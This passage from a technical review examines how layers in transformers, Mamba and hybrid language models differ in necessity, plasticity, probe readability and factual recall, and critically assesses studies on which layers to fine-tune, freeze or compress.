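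Csordás and colleagues found that bypassing a layer in the first half of a model often changed what later layers added. Bypassing one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the output about as much. They then bypassed layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half now had little effect, except for a few near the end. Under the logit lens, the model's top predictions also began to match its final ones around the midpoint.

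They conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction of the current token and does not produce intermediate results for later use. This could help explain why the scoring method matters so much. A multiple-choice test only needs the right option to rank above the others, which may already happen halfway up the stack, while writing an answer requires a good choice at every token. The conclusion also fits the arithmetic errors in Qwen, whose critical layer is near the end of the stack, if that layer helps choose the digit the model is about to write.

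A layer can store knowledge even if other layers do not build on its output. For example, it could retrieve "Seattle" from its weights and add it directly to the current prediction. The main measurements used only ten mathematics problems and recorded the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so they describe how large a layer's effect can be more than how large it usually is.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use more of their layers on harder problems. They compared questions requiring different numbers of facts, and mathematics problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The average depth of the influential layers did not increase with difficulty in either comparison. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as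 halfway through both models. They interpret this as the larger model spreading similar computations over more layers. If so, removing one layer from the larger model would remove a smaller part of each computation.

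## State-space and hybrid models compared with transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from transformers. Researchers can also bypass layers and train adapters in state-space models, but different layers may stand out. Abbes and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on a set of models that included ten transformers from the Qwen3 and Llama families, four sizes of Mamba, Falcon-Mamba-7B, the hybrid Zamba2-2.7B, and RWKV6-3B, from another family of recurrent models.

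### Two rankings of the same layers

They used ten tasks, including programming, school mathematics, reading comprehension and exam questions, and scored every layer twice for each task: once for its necessity, the damage from bypassing it, and once for its plasticity, the size of its LoRA update:

$$P_l = \|\Delta W_l\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_l)_{ij}^2}$$

This shows how far the layer's weights moved, whether or not the move helped. They then ranked the layers by each score and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The table gives the average over the ten tasks for eight of the models, with layers counted from 0.

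| Model | Layers | Correlation | Correlation without layer 0 | Layer 0's share of total necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 61% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | +0.22 | +0.22 | 30% |
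| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | +0.28 | +0.29 | 7% |

All eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters had a negative correlation, with a mean of −0.39. The correlation was close to zero in the two largest transformers. It was between +0.22 and +0.28 in the four Mamba models, +0.54 in RWKV, +0.05 in Zamba2 and −0.02 in Falcon-Mamba.

The families differ clearly on average, but Qwen3-14B and Falcon-Mamba are only 0.04 apart, and both are practically at zero. The individual Mamba correlations are also weak. The two 48-layer Mamba models scored +0.22 and +0.25, but a correlation across 48 layers must exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5 percent level, even if the layers are independent. The better evidence is that all four Mamba sizes had the same sign.

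The depth profiles explain the negative correlation. In Qwen3-8B, layer 0 accounted for 60 percent of the total necessity, while the largest updates were usually in layers 28 to 35. The largest updates in Llama-3.1-8B were also clustered late, in layers 24 to 31, although on one set of science questions, layers 16, 17 and 19 were also among the six most plastic.

In Mamba, the most necessary layers were near both ends of the stack, and the most plastic were mainly in between. For Mamba-790M, Abbes and colleagues list layers 0, 1, 34, 46 and 47 as typical for necessity and 2, 20, 38, 40 and 41 as typical for plasticity. The two lists share no layers for Mamba-790M or Mamba-2.8B and one layer for Mamba-370M, though they describe the two regions as partly overlapping.

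The positive correlation must therefore come mostly from the rest of the ranking. For example, if eight layers have necessity ranks of 1 to 8 in order and plasticity ranks of 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 0.81 even though the two most necessary layers are not the two most plastic. A positive correlation in Mamba does not mean that a researcher can find the layers that change most by looking for the most necessary ones.

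Abbes and colleagues attribute the near-zero values in the largest transformers to a second, early peak in plasticity. This explanation fits Qwen3-32B, where the largest updates were in layers 4 to 6 and 60 to 63, but it fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because their summary lists only a single late cluster for that model, in layers 64 to 79.

### How far the controls go

The table also gives the correlation without layer 0, to check whether that layer alone produces the negative correlation. Leaving out layer 0 changes little, but a rank correlation almost guarantees this result, because a single layer in a 32-layer model can contribute at most about 0.09 to the correlation, however large its necessity.

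A more informative control replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning to test whether the adapters determined where the updates went. Abbes and colleagues retrained 13 models this way, and the correlation with necessity kept its sign in every one. The exact rankings were less stable, with the LoRA and full fine-tuning profiles correlating at 0.96 in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.39 in Qwen3-14B. The control reused the same necessity rankings, so it checked only the update measurement.

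Two transformers differed when their attention and feed-forward networks were measured separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, necessity and plasticity were negatively correlated in both attention (−0.58) and the feed-forward networks (−0.27). In Qwen3-8B, the correlations were −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for the feed-forward networks. The opposition between necessity and plasticity is therefore well supported in Llama, but in Qwen3-8B it depends on which part of the layer is measured.

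### The split inside Zamba2

Zamba2-2.7B allows a comparison within one model. Of its 54 layers, 45 are Mamba layers and 9 also contain attention.

| | Attention layers | Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of layers | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Share of LoRA updates | 36.3% | 63.7% |
| Share of full fine-tuning updates | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| Share of necessity | 10.4% | 89.6% |

In Zamba2, attention layers received almost three times as much LoRA update per layer as Mamba layers, but their necessity was only about 0.6 times as high. Abbes and colleagues conclude that the model's overall correlation of +0.05 is an average over a transformer-like part and a Mamba-like part.

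The shares support the view that the two kinds of layer differ, but they don't show that each kind follows the depth profile of its own model family. Showing this would require separate correlations for the nine attention layers and the 45 Mamba layers. Abbes and colleagues also call the attention blocks "shared", and if several blocks use the same weights, their totals may count the same update more than once.

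Attention may also be indispensable even if its share of necessity is small. An average over ten broad tasks could easily obscure a specific role, such as that of the attention layer where Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the dictionary task jumped.

### Forgetting one task while learning another

Abbes and colleagues next asked whether the correlation predicts forgetting. They measured plasticity on task A and chose either the six most plastic or the six least plastic layers. They then trained adapters in those layers on task A, and afterwards on task B. Forgetting is the ratio of the model's perplexity on task A after and before training on task B:

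$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after B}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before B}}}$$

In transformers, adapting the most plastic layers caused more forgetting than adapting the least plastic ones ($p < 0.001$), but in state-space models the difference was not significant ($p = 0.45$). Abbes and colleagues argue that successive tasks in a transformer overwrite each other in the same narrow group of late layers, while Mamba spreads its updates more widely.

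| Model | Necessity-plasticity correlation | Perplexity on A before B, most plastic layers | Forgetting, most plastic | Forgetting, least plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.48 | 2.01 | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | 1.80 | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | 1.87 | 6.83 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | 1.52 | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | 1.39 | 2.85 | 2.18 |
| Mamba-370M | +0.22 | 8.33 | 2.93 | 1.48 |
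| Mamba-790M | +0.25 | 7.05 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| Mamba-2.8B | +0.28 | 4.78 | 2.68 | 3.45 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | −0.02 | 2.01 | 1.81 | 1.30 |

The overall result for state-space models combines effects in opposite directions. In Mamba-370M, adapting the most plastic layers caused about twice as much forgetting as adapting the least plastic ones, a larger relative gap than in four of the five transformers. In Mamba-2.8B, adapting the least plastic layers caused more forgetting. The two models have similar correlations, so the correlation can't explain the difference.

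The correlation doesn't predict the size of the effect in transformers either. Llama-3.1-8B has the most negative correlation of the five and the smallest relative gap in forgetting, while Qwen3-0.6B has a much weaker correlation and by far the largest gap. This counts against Abbes and colleagues' description of the correlation as a "continuous predictor" of the risk.

A model that has learned a task less well has less to forget, and the transformers had learned task A less well with the least plastic layers. Their average perplexity on it before task B was 2.00, compared with 1.71 with the most plastic layers. The layers that learned less also forgot less, as this would predict, although Abbes and colleagues say the gap in forgetting runs in the opposite direction. Their argument from the size of the gap is better, because the average forgetting ratios, 3.24 for the most plastic layers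 and 2.33 for the least, differ by 39 percent, while the starting perplexities differ by 17 percent. But part of the 39 percent arises because the ratio divides final perplexity by starting perplexity, which was lower for the most plastic layers. Multiplying the average ratios by the average starting perplexities gives final perplexities of roughly 5.5 and 4.7, a difference of about 19 percent.

Differences in how well the models learned task A also complicate the comparison between families. Most of the Mamba models had much higher perplexities on task A than the transformers, so they may have had less task-specific learning to lose. Falcon-Mamba fitted task A about as well as the transformers, and its forgetting went in the same direction as theirs, with a borderline $p$ of 0.055. The comparison would be fairer if every model were trained to a similar improvement on task A.

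Abbes and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which allows updates in all layers but penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task. In Mamba-790M it reduced median forgetting to 1.45, compared with 2.21 when training only the most plastic layers and 1.68 when training only the least plastic. In the transformers they tested, training only the least plastic layers worked at least as well as elastic weight consolidation. This is some evidence that the two families respond differently to restrictions on training, whether or not the correlation is the reason.

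### Does a Mamba layer read the token directly?

In Abbes and colleagues' explanation of the transformer pattern, removing an early layer tends to do more damage because later layers build on what it adds to the residual stream. Training makes larger updates to late layers because they act more directly on the output and changing them disturbs less of the computation. Their measurements of Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights, fit this account. In transformers, layers with higher Fisher information tended to be more necessary and less plastic. In state-space models, the more necessary layers also had higher Fisher information, but they were not less plastic.

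Their explanation for Mamba is less convincing. They say that every Mamba layer "directly reads the current token" through its selective gate, so no layer has the special role that layer 0 has in a transformer. They add that the recurrence's decay factors are below 1, so the effect of a change depends on the distance between two layers and not on the direction from input to output.

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, write a Mamba-2 block's update in the same additive form as a transformer layer's. A deep block therefore receives the original embedding plus the updates from all earlier blocks, as a deep transformer layer does. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, likewise compute each Mamba layer's selection parameters from the hidden states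 that enter it.

A state-space layer's decay factors act along the text within that layer. They don't weaken a disturbance that travels from layer 2 to layer 30, because it passes through the residual stream, which has no such decay.

Abbes and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that necessity divides almost equally between the two halves of a deep stack, but this conclusion doesn't follow from their assumption. They assume that the effect of one layer on another has an upper limit that shrinks with the distance between them. Suppose a model has 48 layers, and the limit on a layer's effect halves with each step away from the output. If every layer reaches its limit, the effects are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, counting back from the last layer, and the last 24 layers account for practically all the necessity. Yet the formula in the proof allows a deviation of only about 4 percentage points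 from an equal split.

Even if the proof worked, it would only remove a reason to expect a negative correlation in Mamba, as Abbes and colleagues acknowledge. It would not predict a positive one. They propose a good test of their idea, feeding the original embedding into every layer of a transformer to see whether the negative correlation disappears, but they have not run it.

Training data may also explain part of the difference. Abbes and colleagues compared Mamba with Qwen3 and Llama, which were trained on different data. The Pythia transformers were trained on the Pile, as Mamba was, so repeating the measurements on Pythia would show whether the negative correlation also appears in a transformer trained on the same data.

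### Where the position of an answer becomes readable

Hoang and colleagues examined what the hidden states contain in a study first released in October 2025. The later revision covers 21 models: six transformers, nine state-space or related recurrent models, and six hybrids. In one task, the models had to retrieve the value of one key from a prompt with 35 key-value pairs. In the other, they had to answer a question from a prompt with 13 documents, one of which contained the answer. At each layer, a linear probe used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict where the answer was in the prompt.

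Each model did both tasks, giving 42 model-task combinations. Probe accuracy peaked before the output in all of them, and in 35 it peaked between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the layers. Among the exceptions, Qwen2.5-32B peaked in the final third on both tasks, and three recurrent models peaked in the first third on the document task.

In some models, accuracy barely fell after its peak. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy on the key-value task reached 100.0 percent at layer 10 of 32 and was still 99.8 percent at the output. As in Jiang's experiments, the location of the peak means little when the curve is this flat. In other models, accuracy fell substantially. The following four models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so they give the cleanest comparison of architectures. Guessing would score 9.1 percent on keys and 14.3 percent on documents.

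| Model | Type | Keys, peak | Keys, output | Documents, peak | Documents, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 99.8% | 85.9% | 63.9% | 45.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 70.7% | 47.1% | 46.5% | 32.8% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | 79.8% | 55.1% | 44.6% | 30.0% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Hybrid | 99.9% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 39.4% |

Adding attention layers to Mamba-2 nearly closed the gap to the transformer on documents and fully closed it on keys. The gap was largest when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. In that position, state-space models averaged 40.7 percent accuracy on keys, compared with 88.2 percent for transformers and 98.2 percent for hybrids. On documents, the state-space models scored 15.2 percent, which is close to guessing. All three families did well when the answer was at the end of the prompt.

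A plausible reason is that the recurrent state has a fixed size. Hoang and colleagues show that, for fixed coefficients, a Mamba-2 head can mix earlier text into later text in at most as many independent ways as its state has rows.

These probes measure access to information in the prompt, so they don't show where the weights store facts. They suggest that information about the answer's position is often easiest to read in the middle layers, whatever the architecture. It becomes harder to read towards the output, perhaps because the model no longer needs the position once it has retrieved the answer.

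### Diversity and steadiness across depth

Hoang and colleagues also measured how varied the hidden states of different tokens are. They put the hidden states of one text into a matrix and computed its singular values, which give the strength of the independent directions in the data. After dividing the values by their sum to obtain $p_k$, they calculated the effective rank:

$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

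The effective rank is 2 when two directions are equally strong, and about 1.4 when one accounts for 90 percent and the other for 10 percent. On average, the transformers kept 87.3 percent of their peak diversity at the output, compared with 55.2 percent for the state-space group and 56.1 percent for the hybrids.

Individual models often differ widely from these averages. DeltaNet, a recurrent model, kept 93.1 percent, while the transformer Qwen2.5-32B kept 63.2 percent. The hybrids ranged from 15.2 to 82.9 percent. When Hoang and colleagues replaced most of the trained weights with random ones, the state-space models and hybrids usually had more diverse outputs than the transformers. These models therefore lose diversity through training, not because of recurrence alone.

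The share of peak diversity that hidden states keep is also a poor guide to whether a probe can read the answer from them. On the key-value task, Mamba2-2.7B kept 10.0 percent of its peak diversity and Mamba2Attn-2.7B kept 11.7 percent, but probe accuracy at the output was 55.1 percent for Mamba2-2.7B and 90.8 percent for Mamba2Attn-2.7B. Even when the hidden states of all tokens lie mostly along a few directions, one of those directions can still encode the answer's position.

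Hoang and colleagues also measured how steadily the hidden state changes across layers. For each entry of the state, they measured how far its value after one layer lay from the midpoint of its values after the neighbouring layers, then divided the average distance by the entry's overall variation. An entry that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 scores zero because it moves in equal steps. Among models with 24 layers, the state-space models changed more steadily than the transformers, with ratios of 0.244 to 0.263 compared with 0.289 to 0.324. The hybrids ranged more widely, and RecurrentGemma was about as unsteady as the transformers. A steady path doesn't make a layer easy to remove, since many small steps in the same direction can add up to a large change.

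### Factual recall in Mamba

Locating stored facts requires different experiments. Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks, so Meng and colleagues' account of how GPT models recall facts can't apply to it unchanged, but information might still move between tokens in the same order.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) was among the first papers to test whether factual recall can be located in Mamba as it can in transformers. Attention knockout was hard to reproduce because information in Mamba reaches later tokens through a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, and through the recurrent state. Neither has separate connections that are easy to cut one at a time. The experiments therefore blocked the flow from a token to all later tokens, which also altered the tokens in between.

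*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* reports a pattern similar to the one Geva and colleagues found in transformers. Blocking information from the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50 percent. Blocking information from the subject lowered it most around layers 20 and 21 and again in layers 43 to 48. The paper suggests that the model has to combine the subject's tokens by around layers 20 and 21, and that it passes the retrieved information to later tokens in layers 43 to 48.

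The editing results point less clearly to particular layers. The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* reports that ROME could change facts across a range of layers and worked best on the output projection, the matrix that writes a block's result back to the residual stream. Edits to another projection in early layers affected unrelated facts, and edits to the gate became unpredictable after layer 30. As with transformers, these edits don't show which layer stored the original fact.

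Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, extended attention knockout to both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. The recurrence makes such an extension possible in principle. If the coefficients stay fixed, the contribution of token $j$ to the output at token $t$ has a weight of

$$T_{t,j} = \gamma_j\,(C_t \cdot B_j) \prod_{u=j+1}^{t} \alpha_u$$

This weight plays the same role as an attention weight. A researcher can set it to zero for one pair of tokens without erasing the rest of the recurrent state. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* reports similarities and differences between Mamba and transformers in how factual information moves, so the similarity to transformers in the 2024 experiments doesn't extend to every aspect of recall.

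A task that takes its answer from the prompt can depend on a much narrower range of layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They found evidence that layer 39 was a key bottleneck, where the convolution moved the names one position forward and the state-space part stored them in a linearly readable form. This result concerns tracking names within a sentence, so the same layer need not matter for facts that Mamba recalls from its weights.

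### What influence scores measure

Mabrok and Zafari propose a score designed specifically for state-space models. For an input $u_k$ at token $k$, it adds up the sizes of its effects on the layer's outputs at that token and all $T-k$ later ones:

$$I(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{T} \left\|\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial u_k}\right\|_F$$

They then average the scores over tokens to compare layers. The last third of the layers scored 11.4 times as high as the first third in Mamba-130M, and 6.7 and 6.3 times as high in two Mamba models with 2.8 billion parameters. They conclude that late layers do most of the demanding processing.

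The score doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures how strongly and for how long a token affects one layer's recurrence. The output $y_j$ comes from that same layer and is not the model's prediction. A layer could keep a strong trace of every token without contributing anything that later layers use. Layer 0 is among the most necessary layers in Mamba-2.8B, even though early layers have the lowest influence scores.

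The published algorithm may also exaggerate differences in memory length. For a state with a single entry, $B = C = 1$ and a decay factor of 0.9, a token's influence over a long text adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. With a decay factor of 0.99, the total is 100. But in Mamba, the step size that sets the decay also scales how much the layer writes to its state, so a layer with slower decay writes less. In this example, the scale would be about 0.105 for the faster decay and 0.010 for the slower one, so both totals would be close to 1. The algorithm uses $B$ without this scaling, so a tenfold difference could appear between two layers whose tokens have nearly the same total effect.

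The algorithm also sums absolute values, so effects that would cancel each other count in full. The scores might still be useful for studying how long a layer retains its input. They changed little between types of prompt. In the model with the highest scores, they averaged 271 for factual questions and 300 for creative writing. The scores therefore provide no evidence that any layer is devoted to a particular task.

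### Which patterns carry over

Among the findings on transformers, the order of steps in factual recall seems to carry over best. Both transformers and Mamba combine the subject's tokens, use information about the relation, and later pass information about the subject forward. The layer numbers and the role of separate feed-forward networks do not carry over. In transformers, state-space models and hybrids, an answer's position also tends to be most readable before the output, although how readable it becomes depends strongly on attention.

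The contrast between necessary early layers and plastic late layers was absent from Mamba and RWKV and had mostly disappeared in the largest transformers, so it should not be assumed outside small and medium-sized transformers. The forgetting experiment doesn't justify using the correlation to make predictions about a new model.

Hybrid models need separate measurements because a few attention layers can change which information is available without making the other layers behave like a transformer's. For the same reason, LayerTracer's result on the hybrid Nemotron can't replace a test on a pure Mamba model.

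## Choosing which layers to train, freeze or compress

The practical test of a layer map is whether using it to choose which layers to train, freeze or compress produces a better model than choosing different layers. The result depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

### Training half of Qwen3-0.6B

Wu and colleagues tested LayerTracer's rule of training the shallow layers and freezing the deep ones in continued pre-training, which resumes next-token training on new text. They trained three copies of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, on about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. They updated only the first 14 layers in one copy, only the last 14 in another, and all 28 in the third. They tested the copies on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of four-option Chinese exam questions, with both likelihood scoring and generation scoring, which here checked whether the right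 answer appeared in the first 16 tokens the model wrote.

| Layers trained | C-Eval, generation | C-Eval, likelihood | CMMLU, generation | CMMLU, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 29.40 | 29.55 | 28.25 | 28.42 |
| All | 26.62 | 26.32 | 25.11 | 25.27 |
| Last half | 25.39 | 25.55 | 25.17 | 25.61 |

Training the first half gave the best score in every column. Wu and colleagues report that its average advantage over training the last half was 15.72 percent across the two tests, but that figure matches C-Eval alone. On CMMLU the advantage was 11.6 percent. These relative gains also mean little when scores are so close to chance. Guessing would score 25, and on C-Eval scored by generation, the three models beat that by 4.4, 1.6 and 0.4 points.

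Wu and colleagues do not report how the model scored before this training. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, gives the base model's scores as 54.68 on C-Eval and 53.29 on CMMLU. Compared with those scores, even the best of the three copies lost about 25 points on each test, which is more than four fifths of the base model's advantage over guessing.

The comparison isn't exact, because the Alibaba team put five solved questions in each prompt and Wu and colleagues used none. The chat version of the model, which had further training and reasoned before answering, scored 44.06 and 44.50 in the same report without solved examples. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a C-Eval score of 50.4 for that version. The prompt format may explain part of the fall to 29, but probably not most of it. If it doesn't explain most of the fall, all three methods damaged the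 model, and training the first half damaged it least.

Another experiment with the same base model shows that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at answering test questions. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) continued the model's training on Tajik text. Its loss on that text fell to 1.95, close to the 1.83 that an 8B model reached after training on books alone. Yet its accuracy on a Tajik reading test stayed near chance at 30.9 percent, and it chose the same answer letter on 55 percent of the questions. Its score on English exam questions fell by 6.2 to 8.5 points.

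A habit like that could also affect LayerTracer's results. If B were the right answer to 32 percent of the questions in one subject, a model that always answered B would score 32 percent there without knowing anything. The advantage of training only the first half of the layers instead of all of them was largest in social science, at 4.9 points on C-Eval and 6.5 on CMMLU, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 in science and engineering. Rotating the order of the answer options would show whether this larger advantage reflects knowledge.

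### How much one run can show

Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero over five repetitions, but they repeated only the evaluation. They ran each finished model five times with deterministic scoring methods, so the five results had to be identical. The standard deviation therefore doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they trained the model again with the data in a different order.

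The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. C-Eval's validation set has about 1,300 questions, so a score near 27 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 4-point gap between training the first half of the layers and training the last half is fairly convincing for these models. The 2.8-point gap between training the first half and training all layers is less convincing. On CMMLU, training all layers was no better than training the last half.

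The full-training run also looks unusual because, according to Wu and colleagues, it ended with a higher training loss than the run that updated only the first half. Full training can reach every combination of weights that half training can, so with suitable settings it should fit the text at least as well. All three runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited full training badly. Labiosa and colleagues had a similar problem with Mistral, where a lower learning rate removed the damage from an adapter.

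The sample outputs only weakly support the claim that freezing deep layers preserves facts. Wu and colleagues show three "good" completions from the model whose first half was trained, but two of them are wrong. One gives Shanghai as the capital of China after 1949, and another gives New York as the capital of the United States. The three completions do stay closer to the topic than those from the model whose last half was trained, which drifted into economic statistics.

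All this evidence comes from a split at the midpoint. For splits after layers 9 and 19, Wu and colleagues trained no models and only calculated a score from LayerTracer's own measurements, so the score can't confirm that LayerTracer is right. The score was highest for the split after layer 19, so it predicts that training 19 layers should work better than training 14, but nobody has checked this.

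### The two assembled hybrids

Wu and colleagues also built two 550-million-parameter models, each with Qwen3 layers in one half and Mamba-2-based layers, which they call Nemotron layers, in the other. In the first model, they trained the Nemotron layers in the shallow half and froze the Qwen3 layers in the deep half. The second model reversed the order.

| Order of layers | C-Eval, generation | C-Eval, likelihood | CMMLU, generation | CMMLU, likelihood |
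|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, then Qwen3 | 20.19 | 29.73 | 20.80 | 28.30 |
| Qwen3, then Nemotron | 16.45 | 25.49 | 16.89 | 24.64 |

They conclude that high-quality pretrained layers belong in the deep half. The four generation scores are little use for measuring knowledge, because all of them are below chance. The models must often have failed to name any option within 16 tokens. The model with Qwen3 layers first performed at chance when scored by likelihood.

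It is also unclear which half of that second model they trained. The main text suggests the deep Nemotron half, but the appendix describes trained Qwen3 layers followed by frozen Nemotron layers. The Nemotron layers probably started from random weights, since layers from a 12-billion-parameter model would be too wide to fit. If so, freezing them would have left an untrained half between the Qwen3 layers and the output, and the model would have failed regardless of where knowledge belongs.

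The better hybrid's likelihood scores of 29.73 and 28.30 are almost the same as the 29.55 and 28.42 of the ordinary Qwen3 model with a trained first half, so replacing the first 14 layers with new ones caused no measurable loss. The long training may have erased whatever was useful in the original layers, or the scores may be too close to chance to show a loss.

### Three conflicting recommendations

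LayerTracer's rule conflicts with the advice from two studies described earlier.

| | Wu and colleagues | Labiosa and colleagues | Abbes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for transformers | Train shallow layers, freeze deep ones | Put repair adapters in the deepest layers | Keep adapters out of the early layers, or protect those layers when tasks come in sequence |
| Goal | Learn from new text without losing knowledge | Solve problems that contain typing errors | Learn a second task without forgetting the first |
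| What they trained | Half of all layers | Adapters in four or five neighbouring layers | Adapters in six layers |
| Measure | Accuracy on exam questions | Accuracy on written-out mathematics | Change in perplexity on the first task |

Wu and colleagues updated about 300 million weights roughly a million times, whereas one of Labiosa and colleagues' five-layer adapters in Llama-3-8B has about 270,000 trainable weights. Over a million updates, a trained layer can drift far from its original state, so freezing it may help simply by preventing that. A small adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, and the main danger is that it disturbs the layers after it. When Labiosa and colleagues widened an adapter in the middle of Phi-3.5 from three layers to five and then seven, the harm grew from 2.8 points to 5.3 and then 7.8.

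The measures probably matter as well. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and the last layers convert the model's state into that letter. Training them on running text could make the model worse at answering in this format while leaving most of the facts intact. Freezing them would then look like a way to preserve knowledge. Abbes and colleagues found that their placement results did not carry over from perplexity to multiple-choice tests, where the advantage of the most plastic layers over the least plastic ones depended on the model family and on the score used to rank the layers.

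Their advice is also in tension with their forgetting experiment, in which transformers forgot less with adapters in the least plastic layers. In small and medium-sized transformers, those tend to be the early layers, which they recommend leaving alone. For preserving old knowledge, the experiment supports the same choice as LayerTracer, which is to leave the late, easily changed layers alone. To test their written recommendation, Abbes and colleagues would have to compare early with late layers directly, without selecting them by plasticity.

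Labiosa and colleagues suggest measuring divergence before training to rule out bad locations for adapters. But they recommend the deepest layers whether a model's divergence shrinks or grows with depth, so the measurement doesn't change their advice. In Llama-3, the deepest layers have the most divergence and adapters also worked best there, so a rule to avoid high divergence would have excluded those layers.

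### Does sensitivity to masking show plasticity?

Differences in goals and training do not rescue the argument behind LayerTracer's rule. Wu and colleagues take a large response to masking as a sign of "higher plasticity for absorbing domain-specific changes". Masking changes the hidden states and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights. The two effects can differ completely, even in a layer with a single weight:

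$$y = wx, \qquad \Delta y_{\text{masking}} = w\,\Delta x, \qquad \Delta y_{\text{training}} = x\,\Delta w$$

If a layer computes $wx$ with $w = 0.1$ and $x = 10$, raising the input by 1 changes the output by 0.1, but raising the weight by 1 changes it by 10. With $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, the two effects are swapped. A layer's response to a changed input is therefore not a reliable guide to its response to a changed weight. Neither number shows whether training would move the weight, because that depends on the gradient the new data produce.

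LayerTracer's score is an even less direct measure of how easily a layer can be retrained, because it mainly reflects the layer at which the query positions stop depending on the examples. That layer's own weights may or may not be easy to retrain.

Calling a layer "sensitive" can suggest that it is receptive and should be trained, or that it is fragile and should be frozen. LayerTracer's two versions gave these opposite recommendations. When Abbes and colleagues measured plasticity directly, it tended to be highest in the late layers of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The rule to train shallow layers could still be right, but not because those layers are highly plastic.

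### Placing adapters by gradient and depth

A score taken from the training gradient is at least closer to the question. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, estimate how much of a model's error an adapter in each layer could correct:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Res}}_l = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}\|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_l\|^2}}$$

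$\theta_l$ is the adapter's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\phi_l$ is the activations that enter the adapter. Large activations produce large gradients by themselves, so the score corrects for this by dividing by the size of the activations. A layer with a gradient of size 6 and activations of size 3 scores 2, while a layer with a gradient of size 4 and activations of size 1 scores 4.

A high score does not guarantee an easy correction. In GPT-2, the early layers scored highest, but their activations varied along only a few directions, which makes training slow and sensitive to noise. Xu and colleagues therefore compared adapters in four layers with high, middle or low scores, and included evenly spaced and randomly chosen layers. The task was to turn structured data into sentences. The table averages the results over three datasets, using a measure of overlap with human-written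 sentences:

| Choice of four layers | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 2.12 | 2.53 |
| Middle scores | 2.48 | 2.73 |
| Lowest scores | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Evenly spaced | 2.45 | 2.66 |
| Random | 2.24 | 2.70 |

Xu and colleagues report that choosing layers with middle scores, rather than those with the lowest scores, improved results on one dataset by 111 percent in GPT-2 Medium and 74 percent in GPT-2 Large. Compared with choosing random layers, the gains were 11 percent and 1 percent. The score also fell steadily with depth in these models, so choosing the middle layers by position would have selected much the same layers.

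That rule fails in a larger model. For Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues placed adapters in five layers and measured accuracy in percent:

| Layers with adapters | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SVAMP | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (highest scores) | 75.8 | 79.4 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Middle scores | 70.0 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Late (lowest scores) | 61.3 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 50.4 |
| Evenly spaced | 68.4 | 79.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
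| All | 70.4 | 89.3 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

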